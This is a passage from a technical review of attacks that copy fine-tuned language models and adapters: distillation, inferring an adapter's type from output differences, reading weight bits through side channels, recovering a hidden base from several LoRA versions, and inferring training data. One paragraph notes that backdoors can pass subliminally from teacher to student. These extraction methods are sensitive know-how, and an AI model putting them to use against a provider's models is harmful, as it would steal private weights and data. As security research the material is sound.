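It is probably worse for customers too, because the same photograph can get two different answers. The adapters can also disagree only so much on real inputs. If each were 88% accurate, they would give the same label on at least 76% of them. Much of the disagreement would have to be in the probabilities or on unusual pictures, so an attacker with realistic pictures might avoid a lot of it by using only the labels. Wang and colleagues did not report testing this.

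### What the difference from the base reveals

StolenLoRA uses the base only as a starting point for training. Yao and colleagues make more direct use of it by running the public base on every query and subtracting its output from the target's:

r(x) = O_target(x) − O_base(x)

Suppose the target gives a restaurant review the logits 2.1, 0.4 and −0.9, while the base gives it 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The differences are 1.8, −0.1 and −1.1, and they come entirely from the private layers. One input isn't enough to learn much about the adapter, so Yao and colleagues collect differences for many inputs and summarise them by how large they are, how often the top answer changes, and how many independent patterns they contain.

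Yao and colleagues then train a simple classifier to recognise the type of private adapter from these summaries. The classifier needs examples, so an attacker would first have to train a range of adapters on the same base and a similar task. The method is mainly meant for other users, such as an auditor who is allowed to see detailed outputs and knows for certain which base was used.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy when it had full logits. Random guessing would score 25% for the type and 33% for the rank. The classifier only had to place the rank in one of three ranges (up to 16, 17 to 128, or above 128). RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 are later relatives of BERT, and the AG News task is to sort news stories by topic.

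| Base and task | Correct type | Correct range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 8 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 21 of 24 | 7 of 12 |
| DeBERTa-v3, MNLI | 12 of 18 | 4 of 9 |
| DeBERTa-v3, AG News | 15 of 18 | 8 of 9 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, all four results for type were better than chance, but only two of the four for rank were. The samples are small, and some cases use the same target with different queries. In a separate comparison of access levels, the classifier identified the type correctly only 41.7% of the time with full logits, so the rates are not very stable.

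It makes sense that rank is harder to infer, because a target with three possible answers returns only three numbers. Its differences can therefore vary in at most three independent directions, whether the adapter's rank is 8 or 256. The classifier has to rely on indirect signs of rank, such as the size of the differences, and these can also depend on the task and the training.

When the target returned only labels, the method did exactly as well as guessing, at 25% for the type and 33% for the rank. Rounding the logits to two decimal places made no difference.

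The method did better at telling whether two services run the same private adapter. Yao and colleagues trained several rank-64 adapters for MNLI with the same settings but different random seeds, then compared services in pairs. On five services the classifier had not seen, the AUC was 0.940, meaning a pair with the same adapter would get a higher similarity score than a pair with different ones 94% of the time. At a threshold that caught 95% of true matches in a separate set of services, 10% of the non-matching test pairs also passed.

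That could help an owner who suspects a stolen adapter is running elsewhere, though a false-match rate of 10% is too high to support an accusation. The method also requires full logits and control over the queries. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, had only one log-probability per token and no control over the prompts. Across 182 model variants, they could detect descendants of a known model with an AUC of 0.85 to 1.00, but could not identify which descendant a service was running.

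### Free text, unfamiliar adapters and wrong bases

Comparing the two models' scores becomes unreliable once they have written different words. Yao and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the models when each wrote freely and when both read the same reference text. After eight tokens, a standard measure of the distance between the models' probabilities was about 12 to 13 in free writing and 0.4 to 0.6 with shared text. Most of the apparent difference in free writing therefore came from the difference in text.

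In one of three runs, the classifier's accuracy at recognising the type fell from 75% after two tokens to 25% after 32. In the other two runs, it did no better than guessing at any length.

When Yao and colleagues limited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a one-token answer, the classifier correctly identified the type in all 36 cases and the range of ranks in all 27. But an ordinary chatbot doesn't give an attacker a one-token answer or the scores behind it.

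The owner may also have used a method the attacker has no examples of. Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on LoRA adapters of ranks 8, 64 and 256, and added a test meant to reject anything else. The test rejected all 15 cases of one unfamiliar type and 42 of 60 with unfamiliar ranks. But it accepted all 15 cases of DoRA, a close variant of LoRA, and all 15 that combined LoRA with a new output layer, and the classifier labelled all 30 as ordinary LoRA of a known rank. Owners do use LoRA with a new output layer, so an attacker could confidently misidentify a common kind of target.

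Small errors about the base did less harm. Yao and colleagues kept the target fixed and changed the base that the attacker ran, for example by storing its weights at lower precision, using another tokeniser or giving it 100 more steps of pre-training. The differences grew by at most 19%. The classifier still recognised the type every time, and its accuracy on rank was between 63% and 82%, compared with 71% for the exact base.

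The perfect score for adapter type may mean little, because Yao and colleagues' main set of known adapters for this task contained only LoRA. If this test used the same set, there was only one type to choose from. All the changes were also mild, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker has picked a different model from the same family.

A test for detecting a wrong base did no better than chance overall, and it flagged the exact base as wrong 75% of the time. An outsider would therefore have to confirm the base by other means before trusting the rest of the method's results.

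### Whether knowing the adapter's type helps to copy it

Knowing the target's adapter type should help an attacker, who could train an adapter of the same type and search fewer possibilities. Yao and colleagues tested this with BERT on MNLI. Their two-stage attack used some queries to identify the type and the rest to train an adapter of that type. With the largest number of queries, its copies matched the target's predictions on 81.1% of inputs, compared with 79.1% for ordinary distillation and 77.4% for an adapter of the wrong type.

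The two-stage attack therefore had a small lead at the end, but it didn't reach 80% or 82% agreement with fewer queries. To reach 80%, it needed 200 queries in each of three runs, while ordinary distillation needed 100. To reach 82%, it needed 2,000 queries in each run, while distillation needed 100 in one run and 2,000 in the other two. If the attacker already knew the type from another source, the first stage would require no queries, and the two-stage attack could compare more favorably.

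A second experiment compared the end results of different attack methods, including a slower one in which the attacker first makes an ordinary distilled copy and then converts it into an adapter for the public base.

| Model | Agreement with target | Accuracy | Stored size | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original private adapter | 100% | 72.2% | 10.2 MB | not given |
| Adapter of the inferred type | 37.7% | 35.6% | 10.2 MB | 1.00 |
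| Adapter of the true type | 35.8% | 33.2% | 10.2 MB | 1.00 |
| Adapter of a wrong type | 33.3% | 32.3% | 1.9 MB | 0.98 |
| Ordinary distilled model | 33.9% | 33.3% | 268.5 MB | 0.60 |
| Distilled, then converted | 56.3% | 51.7% | 10.2 MB | 4.46 |

Nearly all the copies, including the one whose attacker knew the true type, did little better than guessing, which gives about 33% on MNLI. The copies had not learned the task, so this experiment provides little evidence about the value of knowing the type. The results are also far below the 81% agreement in the first experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference.

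The converted copy was the only one that clearly worked, but it took more than four times as much training. A converted adapter is normally no better than the distilled model it imitates, so that model was presumably much better trained than the ordinary one in the table. The extra training may therefore explain the copy's success. The attacker also needs the public base for the conversion. The result is evidence against training an adapter of the inferred type directly, but it leaves open whether using the base at all is worthwhile.

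### Evidence from generative models

Nobody has run a clean same-base comparison on a large commercial chatbot, but research on distillation gives some indication of the likely result. *CompassOPD* (2026) compares teachers for Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The student writes its own answers, and the method corrects them using the teacher's scores. With a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher, the student's reasoning kept improving. With a teacher from the newer Qwen3.5 family, it improved a little and then stopped, even though the student had first trained on that teacher's answers. Replacing a small Qwen3.5 teacher with a much more capable one made hardly any difference, so the teacher's ability was not limiting the student.

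This supports the view that related models learn from each other more easily. However, the method normally uses the teacher's score for every token, which few services provide. The models were also related models of different sizes, not two versions of one base.

Training on a teacher's written answers can work well when the teacher and student come from different model families. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), students built on Qwen2.5 learned from Google's Gemma-2 models and improved on all five tasks tested. The teachers had a large lead on these tasks, so the students had plenty to learn.

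Attacks on closed models have to work without the base, because nobody outside the company has it. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) copied the ability to grade other models' answers from targets that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attacker saw only the outputs and did not know the target's model family. It asked for a score for each answer and derived pairwise comparisons and rankings from the scores, instead of paying for those separately. Comparisons derived from the targets' scores matched the targets' direct comparisons about 89% of the time. The best copies reached 73.3% accuracy on scores, 87.0% on comparisons and 71.6% on rankings.

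Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* that better-chosen questions also reduce the number of queries needed to copy medical and financial knowledge. Their attacker uses the copy's errors and uncertainty to decide what to ask next, much as StolenLoRA does with pictures.

Changing the training method may help too, although the evidence conflicts. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024) describes a method that uses the target's answers to rank the copy's own attempts. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, it reached its best result with about 87% fewer queries than plain imitation. But *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) found that, at 1,000 queries, this method and another elaborate one did not consistently beat training directly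 on the answers. The savings on one test are therefore weak evidence that the method works better in general.

A student that shares its teacher's base can pick up the teacher's traits from text unrelated to them, which mostly doesn't happen in ordinary distillation across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes this effect, called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. For example, a student can pick up a teacher's love of cats by training on text the teacher wrote that has nothing to do with cats. This happens most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model.

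In the version used in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the teacher continues lists of numbers, and the researchers remove any visible reference to the trait. They train the student, a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the same base, on 10,000 of these lists, then ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to its hidden representations, and the student learns a vector in a similar direction. That would explain why the base matters, since another model may represent the same animal along a different direction.

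An attacker using the same base could therefore copy traits of the target that never appear in the collected answers. The attacker's copy might also inherit a backdoor, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student this way. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the student only sometimes inherits the trait, and a preference such as liking cats is very different from a skill such as legal work.

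Attacks on the private training data show a similar pattern. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model with a base to recover examples from the fine-tuning data. The attack worked best with the matching base but still worked with other bases. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) studied attacks that test whether a particular text was in the training data. These worked best with a comparison model that the attacker had trained on similar data, and second best with the public base.

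### What the base is worth to an attacker

Starting from a strong pre-trained model improves the copy most, and an attacker can often use one other than the owner's base. Matching the owner's base improves the copy further. In the cleanest comparison, Krishna and colleagues' test with two sizes of BERT, matching added 3.2 points on MNLI and 1.8 on SQuAD. StolenLoRA reports a much larger gap, but this is at best an upper limit on the benefit of matching, because the attacker's alternative base was so different.

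The exact base matters more for the form of the copy. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the stolen adapters took up 10.2 megabytes, while distilled models took up 268 to 439. But an adapter runs only with the base loaded, so it may not need less memory. Serving the adapter of the inferred type took about 2.4 gigabytes, while serving the distilled models took 1.5 to 4.1.

An attacker who fits an adapter to hidden representations, as Xie and colleagues did, also needs the right base to compute the matching values.

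Hiding the base therefore does little to stop customers from training a rival model if another public model is about as good. It does more to stop someone who wants a working adapter for the same base or needs to compare the fine-tuned model's outputs with the base's. Even then, the model's answers remain a risk, because customers can use them to train a copy on a different base.

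## How much do the base's weights reveal about the fine-tuned weights?

After full fine-tuning, most weights are still close to their public starting values, so an attacker who can read part of the target's memory can fill in much of the rest from the base. The weights change least during light fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and most during continued pre-training. However, even tiny changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour, and the base alone does not reveal those changes.

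### The gap between a base and its descendants

Al Rafi and colleagues examined 70 pre-trained and 170 fine-tuned models, all widely downloaded and mostly of BERT's generation. They compared each weight of a fine-tuned model with the weight in the same position in its base. Almost half of the weights differed by less than 0.002, and most by less than 0.01. When they compared a fine-tuned model with an unrelated base of the same architecture, the differences were at least 20 times as large, and fewer than 3% of the weights differed by less than 0.002.

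The fine-tuning task made little difference to the weights. When BERT-base was fine-tuned for nine tasks, the weights of the resulting models differed by less than 0.002 on average in every layer except the last. Owners of classifiers add that layer during fine-tuning, so it has no counterpart in the base. A model that generates text normally keeps the base's output layer, so this exception does not apply to it.

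Fine-tuned weights are close to the base's because they started there, not because the training data was similar. Al Rafi and colleagues trained the image model ResNet-18 twice on the same pictures, once from public weights and once from scratch. The fine-tuned version hardly differed from its base in almost all layers, but was at least 20 times further from the version trained from scratch.

### Why the weights move so little

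Adam, the usual training method for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. Over T steps at learning rate η, a weight moves by about η × T if every step goes in the same direction, and by less if some steps cancel. At a learning rate of 0.000005, 600 steps can move a weight by up to about 0.003.

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured the movement of a whole model as

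‖θ_f − θ_0‖ / ‖θ_0‖

where θ_0 and θ_f are lists of all the weights before and after training, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. After 600 steps of fine-tuning on worked examples, the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B had moved by 0.13% at a learning rate of 0.0000005, by 0.6% at ten times that rate and by 3.7% at a hundred times. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) likewise reports that distance from the base grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, in a model with 30 million parameters.

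The distance the weights move grows more slowly than the length of training. At the middle rate, Shiromani's model moved only about three times as far in 10,000 steps as in 600. Al Rafi and colleagues trained BERT-large for 30 passes through the data instead of the usual three. In the layer they tracked, the average change per pass peaked at about 0.0015 around the ninth pass and fell below 0.0002 by the thirtieth.

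### From close weights to a copied model

Al Rafi and colleagues built a two-stage attack, Decepticon, on these findings. In the first stage, the attacker identifies the base from the timing of the target's calculations. A graphics processor runs a model as hundreds or thousands of small programs, and their order and running times form a pattern. Al Rafi and colleagues turned these patterns into pictures and trained an image classifier to name the base from their pool of 70. The classifier was right for 90.8% of about 350 test recordings. Some variants, such as the French and Russian versions of BERT, have the same timing, so the researchers proposed distinguishing them by their answers to chosen queries.

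This stage may work less well outside the laboratory. The patterns depended heavily on the software and the developer, and even two BERT-large models from different developers had quite different patterns. Running a fine-tuned model on other software might therefore change its pattern. The 1,787 recordings also came from only 240 models. If Al Rafi and colleagues split the recordings at random into training and test sets, the classifier had trained on other recordings of most of the models in the test.

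In the second stage, the attacker uses the base to decide which parts of the target's weights to read. A computer stores a number as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction whose bits run from most to least important. In one example, fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.018 to 0.01908. In the 32-bit format, the first 12 bits stay the same, the next two change, and the last 18 have too little effect to matter. An attacker who read only the two changed bits and took the rest from the base would get 0.01946, an error of about 0.0004.

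For one randomly chosen pair of models, Al Rafi and colleagues found that this would let the attacker correctly skip reading 90% of the weights and 85% of the bits. A new output layer would have to be read in full, but it made up at most 0.009% of the weights. The attacker might also be able to skip the earliest layers. When the researchers replaced the first two layers of a fine-tuned question-answering model with the base's, its accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 79.1%, but replacing six layers cut it to 64.6%.

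Their copy of a BERT-large model gave the same answer as the target to 94% of 10,570 questions, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the target's. Inputs altered to fool the copy also fooled the target 90.6% of the time, compared with at most 38% for inputs altered to fool any of eight models trained on the target's answers to 18,000 queries. Those eight started from randomly chosen bases, so a model trained on the target's answers from the right base might have done better.

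### What the attack takes for granted

Al Rafi and colleagues measured how close the fine-tuned weights are to the base's, how accurate the timing test is and how many bits an attacker could skip. They did not measure how quickly or reliably anyone can read chosen bits from the memory of a large language model. For that they relied on earlier work, which had recovered 8-bit weights from small image models. The 94% agreement therefore shows how good a copy can be if the reading succeeds.

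Skipping 90% of the weights in a model with seven billion still leaves 700 million to recover, and Al Rafi and colleagues say the earlier method needed thousands of attempts to reveal part of a single weight. An intruder who can copy the whole weights file doesn't need the base, so the attack is useful only to someone with slow or partial access to the machine.

### Weight changes in current language models

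Owners now often train a language model in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate worked examples, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts. Shiromani measured how far each stage moved the weights from the preceding checkpoint in published models with one to eight billion parameters.

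| Stage | Cases | Change relative to the weights' size | Stored weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of pre-training | 2 | 37–38% | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 15–16% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, straight from the base | 5 | 0.06–0.15% | 53–72% |
| DPO | 5 | 0.04–0.14% | 26–79% |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO | 4 | 0.05–0.11% | 60–79% |

These percentages are easier to compare with the 2023 results when converted to absolute changes. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that weights in current language models have standard deviations of 0.015 to 0.05. For weights of that size, a 15% change is typically 0.002 to 0.008, similar to the changes in models of BERT's generation. A 0.1% change is typically 0.00005 or less. Supervised fine-tuning therefore still leaves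 the weights close to the base's, and reinforcement learning leaves them much closer.

The two supervised cases in the table are large training runs by a model developer. If a company fine-tunes briefly on its own examples, the weights may stay much closer to the base's, as they did in Shiromani's 600-step runs.

The gap between the public and private weights also depends on which checkpoint is public. If the owner applies only reinforcement learning to a public chat model, the private weights differ from the public ones by about 0.1%. If the owner starts from a plain pre-trained model and does supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, most of the gap comes from the supervised fine-tuning.

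Continued pre-training moves a model's weights much further than the fine-tuning that follows it. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) describes a model that was first trained on large amounts of Tibetan text and then fine-tuned on worked examples. The first stage moved each component's weights by 2.29 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, and the second moved them by 0.358. This is only one model, but it suggests that an attack that relies on the fine-tuned weights being close to the base's would work poorly on a product such as Cursor's Composer 2, which had heavy additional training.

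### Why so many weights stay exactly the same

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning and related methods such as DPO left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged in ten published models. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They counted any difference below 0.00001 as no change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted every change in the stored value and found 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

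Rounding explains much of the difference between the two kinds of training. Most large models store their weights in a 16-bit format that leaves gaps between the values it can represent. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that a weight's stored value changes only after the weight has moved by about 1/256 of its size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, 0.000003 per step, the weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction to move that far. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which small steps add up, so a weight can move during training without changing in the stored model.

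Mukherjee and colleagues also point to the training data as a reason weights stay unchanged. Training has little to correct when the text is something the model would probably have generated itself. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own best answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only 7% to 8% unchanged.

An attacker can't assume that a particular target's weights are mostly identical to the base's, because published measurements differ widely. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the parameters changed in every version of Qwen3-14B it examined, including one trained with reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found that 68.3% were unchanged in a reinforcement-learning model built on Qwen3-14B-Base. The two studies may have compared different checkpoints or stored the weights at different precision.

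The base gives some indication of where fine-tuning changed the weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. In the block they examined, of the positions that changed in either model of a pair, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Studies disagree about how the changes are spread across layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly changes the middle layers and that supervised fine-tuning also changes the output layer substantially.

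### A short distance in an unknown direction

An attacker who knows that the target's weights are within 0.1% of the base's still doesn't know in which direction they changed. With billions of weights, a vast number of models lie at that distance, and nearly all of them behave much like the base. Shiromani compared how much each real change and random changes of the same size affected the model's next-word probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning had about five times the effect of a random change, reinforcement learning about 400 to 1,500 times, and DPO about 400 to 23,000 times. The smallest changes therefore have the most effect for their size, and guessing at random would not reproduce them.

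The attacker also can't assume that full fine-tuning makes a low-rank change to the weights, as a LoRA adapter does. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes from reinforcement learning and related methods had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, even though they affected only a minority of the weights.

### How far the difference can be compressed

Storage research gives another way to estimate how much the base leaves unknown. If someone can rebuild a fine-tuned model exactly from its base and a small file, that file contains all the missing information. Wang and colleagues recorded which bits differed between each fine-tuned model and its base, then compressed that record. Within a family of models, the sign bit almost never differed, and most differences were in the least significant bits. Between unrelated models, the differences were spread almost evenly over nearly all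 the bits.

This method, together with the removal of duplicate parts, shrank a collection of 1,742 models by 49.5%. A compressor that ignored the base and removed only duplicate files reached 34.6%, so knowing the base helped less than the closeness of the weights might suggest. The least significant bits look almost random, so they compress poorly. When a 16-bit model shrinks by half, someone who has only the base still lacks up to eight bits per weight. Decepticon needs far fewer because its copy only has to behave like the target.

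The savings are much larger from one step of reinforcement learning to the next. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of stored weights did not change in a single step. For a model with seven billion parameters, they could send a 140-megabyte file of changes instead of the full 14 gigabytes of weights, with no loss. Anyone who had the starting weights and intercepted every file could rebuild the private model exactly, so the files need the same protection as the weights.

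An approximate copy of the difference between the base's weights and the fine-tuned weights can be very small. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) describes a method that records only whether each weight went up or down, plus one list of scaling factors per matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that takes about 2.1 megabytes, compared with 33.6 megabytes for the 16-bit weights.

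Some differences even survive the loss of most of their entries. In a method called DARE, each entry of the difference is kept with probability p and divided by p, and the others become zero. Shiromani predicts the damage as

(1 − p) / (p × ρ)

where ρ is the effect of the real difference divided by its effect when every entry gets a random sign. The damage is a fraction of the whole effect of the fine-tuning. For one reinforcement-learning model, ρ was 474. Keeping a random tenth of the entries should cause damage of 0.9 / (0.1 × 474), or 1.9%, and Shiromani measured 2.0%. For the supervised models in the table above, ρ was only 3 to 3.5. The same formula gives damage of more than 250%, which means that the method fails.

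Shiromani studied this to compress and merge models, but the result suggests that hiding most of the weights may not protect a model trained with reinforcement learning. An attacker who learned the exact values of a random tenth of the weight changes could reproduce nearly all of the changes' effect.

### Recovering a hidden base from several versions

Inference can also run in the opposite direction, from fine-tuned models to a secret base. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, considered a developer who publishes several LoRA versions of a model but keeps the original private. The developer has merged each adapter into the weights, so version i of a matrix is

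W_i′ = W + M_i

where W is the hidden base matrix and M_i is an adapter of low rank. Nobody can separate W from M_i by looking at one version. With several versions, W is what they have in common.

Suppose a 3×3 base matrix has 5s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and three rank-1 adapters each change a different diagonal entry. The fine-tuned versions have diagonals of (7, 5, 5), (5, 8, 5) and (5, 5, 9). The original is easy to guess because each diagonal entry is still 5 in two of the three versions. Real adapters change thousands of numbers at once, but each adapter still changes the matrix in only a few independent directions.

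Horwitz and colleagues find W by repeated correction:

1. Average all the versions to get a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract the estimate from each version and keep only the r strongest patterns in what remains, where r is the adapter's rank. This is the estimate of that adapter.
3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its version, and average the results to get a better estimate of W.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

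Two versions are not enough, because there are many ways to split their difference into two low-rank parts. A third version can remove this ambiguity if the adapters are unrelated. Any direction that appears both in the difference between versions 1 and 2 and in the difference between versions 1 and 3 must then come from version 1's adapter.

The attacker doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks in advance. Subtracting one version from another removes W and leaves M_i − M_j, whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. Horwitz and colleagues recovered every rank correctly by combining these limits for all pairs.

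They tested the method on an image classifier, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model Mistral-7B. With five versions of the classifier, the recovered model's inner representations were almost identical to the original's, while a simple average of the versions was still far from the original. They also reversed the DPO training of Mistral-7B, and the recovered model wrote nearly the same text as the original. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors, and the method needs no training data.

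Horwitz and colleagues were mainly concerned about safety, since a developer might publish only versions trained to refuse dangerous requests. The method also exposes the adapters, because anyone who has W can subtract it from each version. However, the attacker needs the full weights of several LoRA versions of the same base, which an ordinary online service does not provide. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer that had released a leading model in this way. The method would also not work directly on full fine-tunes, whose changes are not low-rank.

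### What the difference reveals about the training data

Someone who has both sets of weights can also learn about the owner's training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for public texts that, used as training data, would have moved the base's weights towards the fine-tuned weights. They assumed that the attacker knows the training method and the number of steps.

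The attacker starts with a large public collection, such as Wikipedia passages, and lets the fine-tuned model label each text. For each text x, the attacker then works out u(x), the step that the weights would take if the base trained on it. The aim is to choose a set of texts that maximises

Σ u(x) · (θ_f − θ_0)

so that their combined steps point from the base towards the fine-tuned model. To save computation, Morris and colleagues used only the last layer. They also repeated the calculation at points between the two models, because the best direction can change during training.

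They then trained a fresh copy of the base on 1,000 selected texts. The table shows its accuracy on three classification tasks with GPT-2 medium. The fine-tuned model labeled the random texts too.

| Task | Random texts | Selected texts | Owner's real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

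The difference between the weights clearly helped to find useful training texts, but it revealed much less about what the owner's texts said. For news topics, the overlap between the selected texts' vocabulary and that of the real data rose only from 82.3% to 85.0%. When Morris and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on web documents, it did hardly better than choosing the most predictable texts. An attacker could use the method to build a substitute dataset, but not to recover a confidential document missing from the public collection.

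Checking whether a particular document was in the training data is easier and doesn't require the fine-tuned weights. The attacker only needs the probabilities that the base and the fine-tuned model give to the document's words. A model's loss on a text is high when it gives the words low probabilities. Some texts have a low loss under every model, so a low loss under the fine-tuned model is weak evidence by itself. It is much stronger evidence when the base's loss on the same text is high.

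*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* reports results for this comparison with the public model Pythia-1B. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of training texts from other texts. The protected models were trained with differential privacy, which adds noise and limits the influence of any single example. They used ε = 8, where a lower ε means stricter protection.

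| What the owner trained | Data unlike the base's | Data like the base's | Data unlike the base's, protected | Data like the base's, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Vectors in front of the input | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Last layer only | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| All weights | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Without protection, the comparison identified training texts very well in most cases. LoRA leaked less on data unlike the base's, but its average AUC of 0.66 combines 0.51 on dialogue summaries with 0.82 on German Wikipedia. Differential privacy brought the results close to guessing. It was less effective when the attacker used a comparison model trained on similar private data. That attack still had an average AUC of 0.73 on data unlike the base's and 0.78 on data like it. With the far stricter setting of ε = 0.1, these averages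 fell to 0.61 and 0.64.

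## Can two parties fine-tune together without exposing the adapter?

A provider may want to train its adapter on a customer's examples. Suppose a software company has an adapter that sorts medical letters, and a hospital has correctly labeled letters. Both can download the base model. The company doesn't want the hospital to get its adapter, and the hospital can't hand over its patients' letters.

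Several protocols let a provider and a customer train together without showing the provider the data, but they show the customer enough of each step to copy the adapter. VeilTune (Xie et al., November 2026) hides every step by running the training in MPC. It works on a small model, but training on a few dozen examples takes terabytes of traffic. It also doesn't stop a customer from copying the finished model through its answers.

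### What three protocols show the customer

*A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes SAP, in which the provider gives the customer the model's lowest layers and keeps the rest. The customer runs its text through those layers, adds random noise to the resulting vectors and sends them to the provider, which runs the upper layers and returns the output. Only the customer has the labels, so it works out how the output should change and sends this to the provider, which uses it to update the adapter.

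When the customer held six of RoBERTa-large's 24 blocks and noise was added, an attack on the customer's text missed about 62% of the tokens, and the model lost about one point of accuracy. Most of that protection came from the six blocks, since the attack missed 59% of the tokens even without noise.

*PrivTuner with Homomorphic Encryption and LoRA* (Li, Yu and Zhao, 2024) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers while they stay encrypted. The provider runs the base and the adapter on the customer's encrypted examples. The customer decrypts the predictions and sends back the loss, which measures how wrong they were. Li and colleagues say that working out the model's weight matrix from these predictions is computationally infeasible. That may be true when the base is secret, but it doesn't rule out the customer making a working copy of the adapter when it can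 download the base.

*SecP-Tuning* (2025) uses MPC. The customer sends one share of its input to each of two servers, which also hold shares of the model. Each server computes a share of the logits, and the customer adds the two shares together. Training normally uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the error, and then updates the weights. These two steps took 73% of the running time on RoBERTa-large in MPC, so SecP-Tuning avoids them. It instead tunes a sequence of vectors placed in front of the input. The customer tries many variations of these vectors and uses the losses to choose the next ones.

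All three designs treat the whole model as the provider's secret, although their experiments used public models. Xie and colleagues asked what happens when the base is public and only the adapter is secret, which required some changes to the designs. For example, the customer keeps the tuned vectors in the original SecP-Tuning, so Xie and colleagues adapted it to tune a provider's LoRA adapter. They also interpreted SAP's output as the hidden representations after the last adapted block, whereas Shen and colleagues call it only the model's output. If the provider returned logits instead, SAP would probably leak about as much as PrivTuner.

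### How the customer copies the adapter

The customer runs the public base with an adapter of the same shape as the provider's and adjusts that adapter until the model gives the values seen during training on the same inputs. Xie and colleagues assume that the rank and position of the provider's adapter are public.

The target was a rank-4 adapter in 16 matrices of RoBERTa-large, so it had 16 × 4 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 131,072 trained numbers. The provider first trained it on 4,000 examples of its own, or 1,905 for the hardest task. The adapter was then trained for 1,000 more steps on the customer's data, 16 labelled examples per possible answer. On SST-2, which has two possible answers, the customer had 32 examples, and every step used all of them.

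The table shows how often the copy agreed with the finished adapter when the customer used only the values from the last step. Yelp is another task of classifying opinions as positive or negative, and RTE involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the rows with added sentences, the customer also put 512 unlabelled public sentences into the last step but left them out of the training loss, so it was still following the protocol.

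| What the customer used | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own examples only, compared with the SAP and PrivTuner adapters | 90.6% | 92.2% | 89.8% | 72.4% |
| SAP, hidden representations | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 93.0% |
| PrivTuner, logits | 93.2% | 93.8% | 90.0% | 66.7% |
| PrivTuner, logits with added sentences | 97.8% | 98.3% | 95.3% | 87.8% |
| Own examples only, compared with the SecP-Tuning adapter | 88.1% | 90.2% | 89.8% | 72.0% |
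| SecP-Tuning, logits | 91.0% | 92.0% | 89.7% | 69.1% |
| SecP-Tuning, logits with added sentences | 94.3% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 82.9% |

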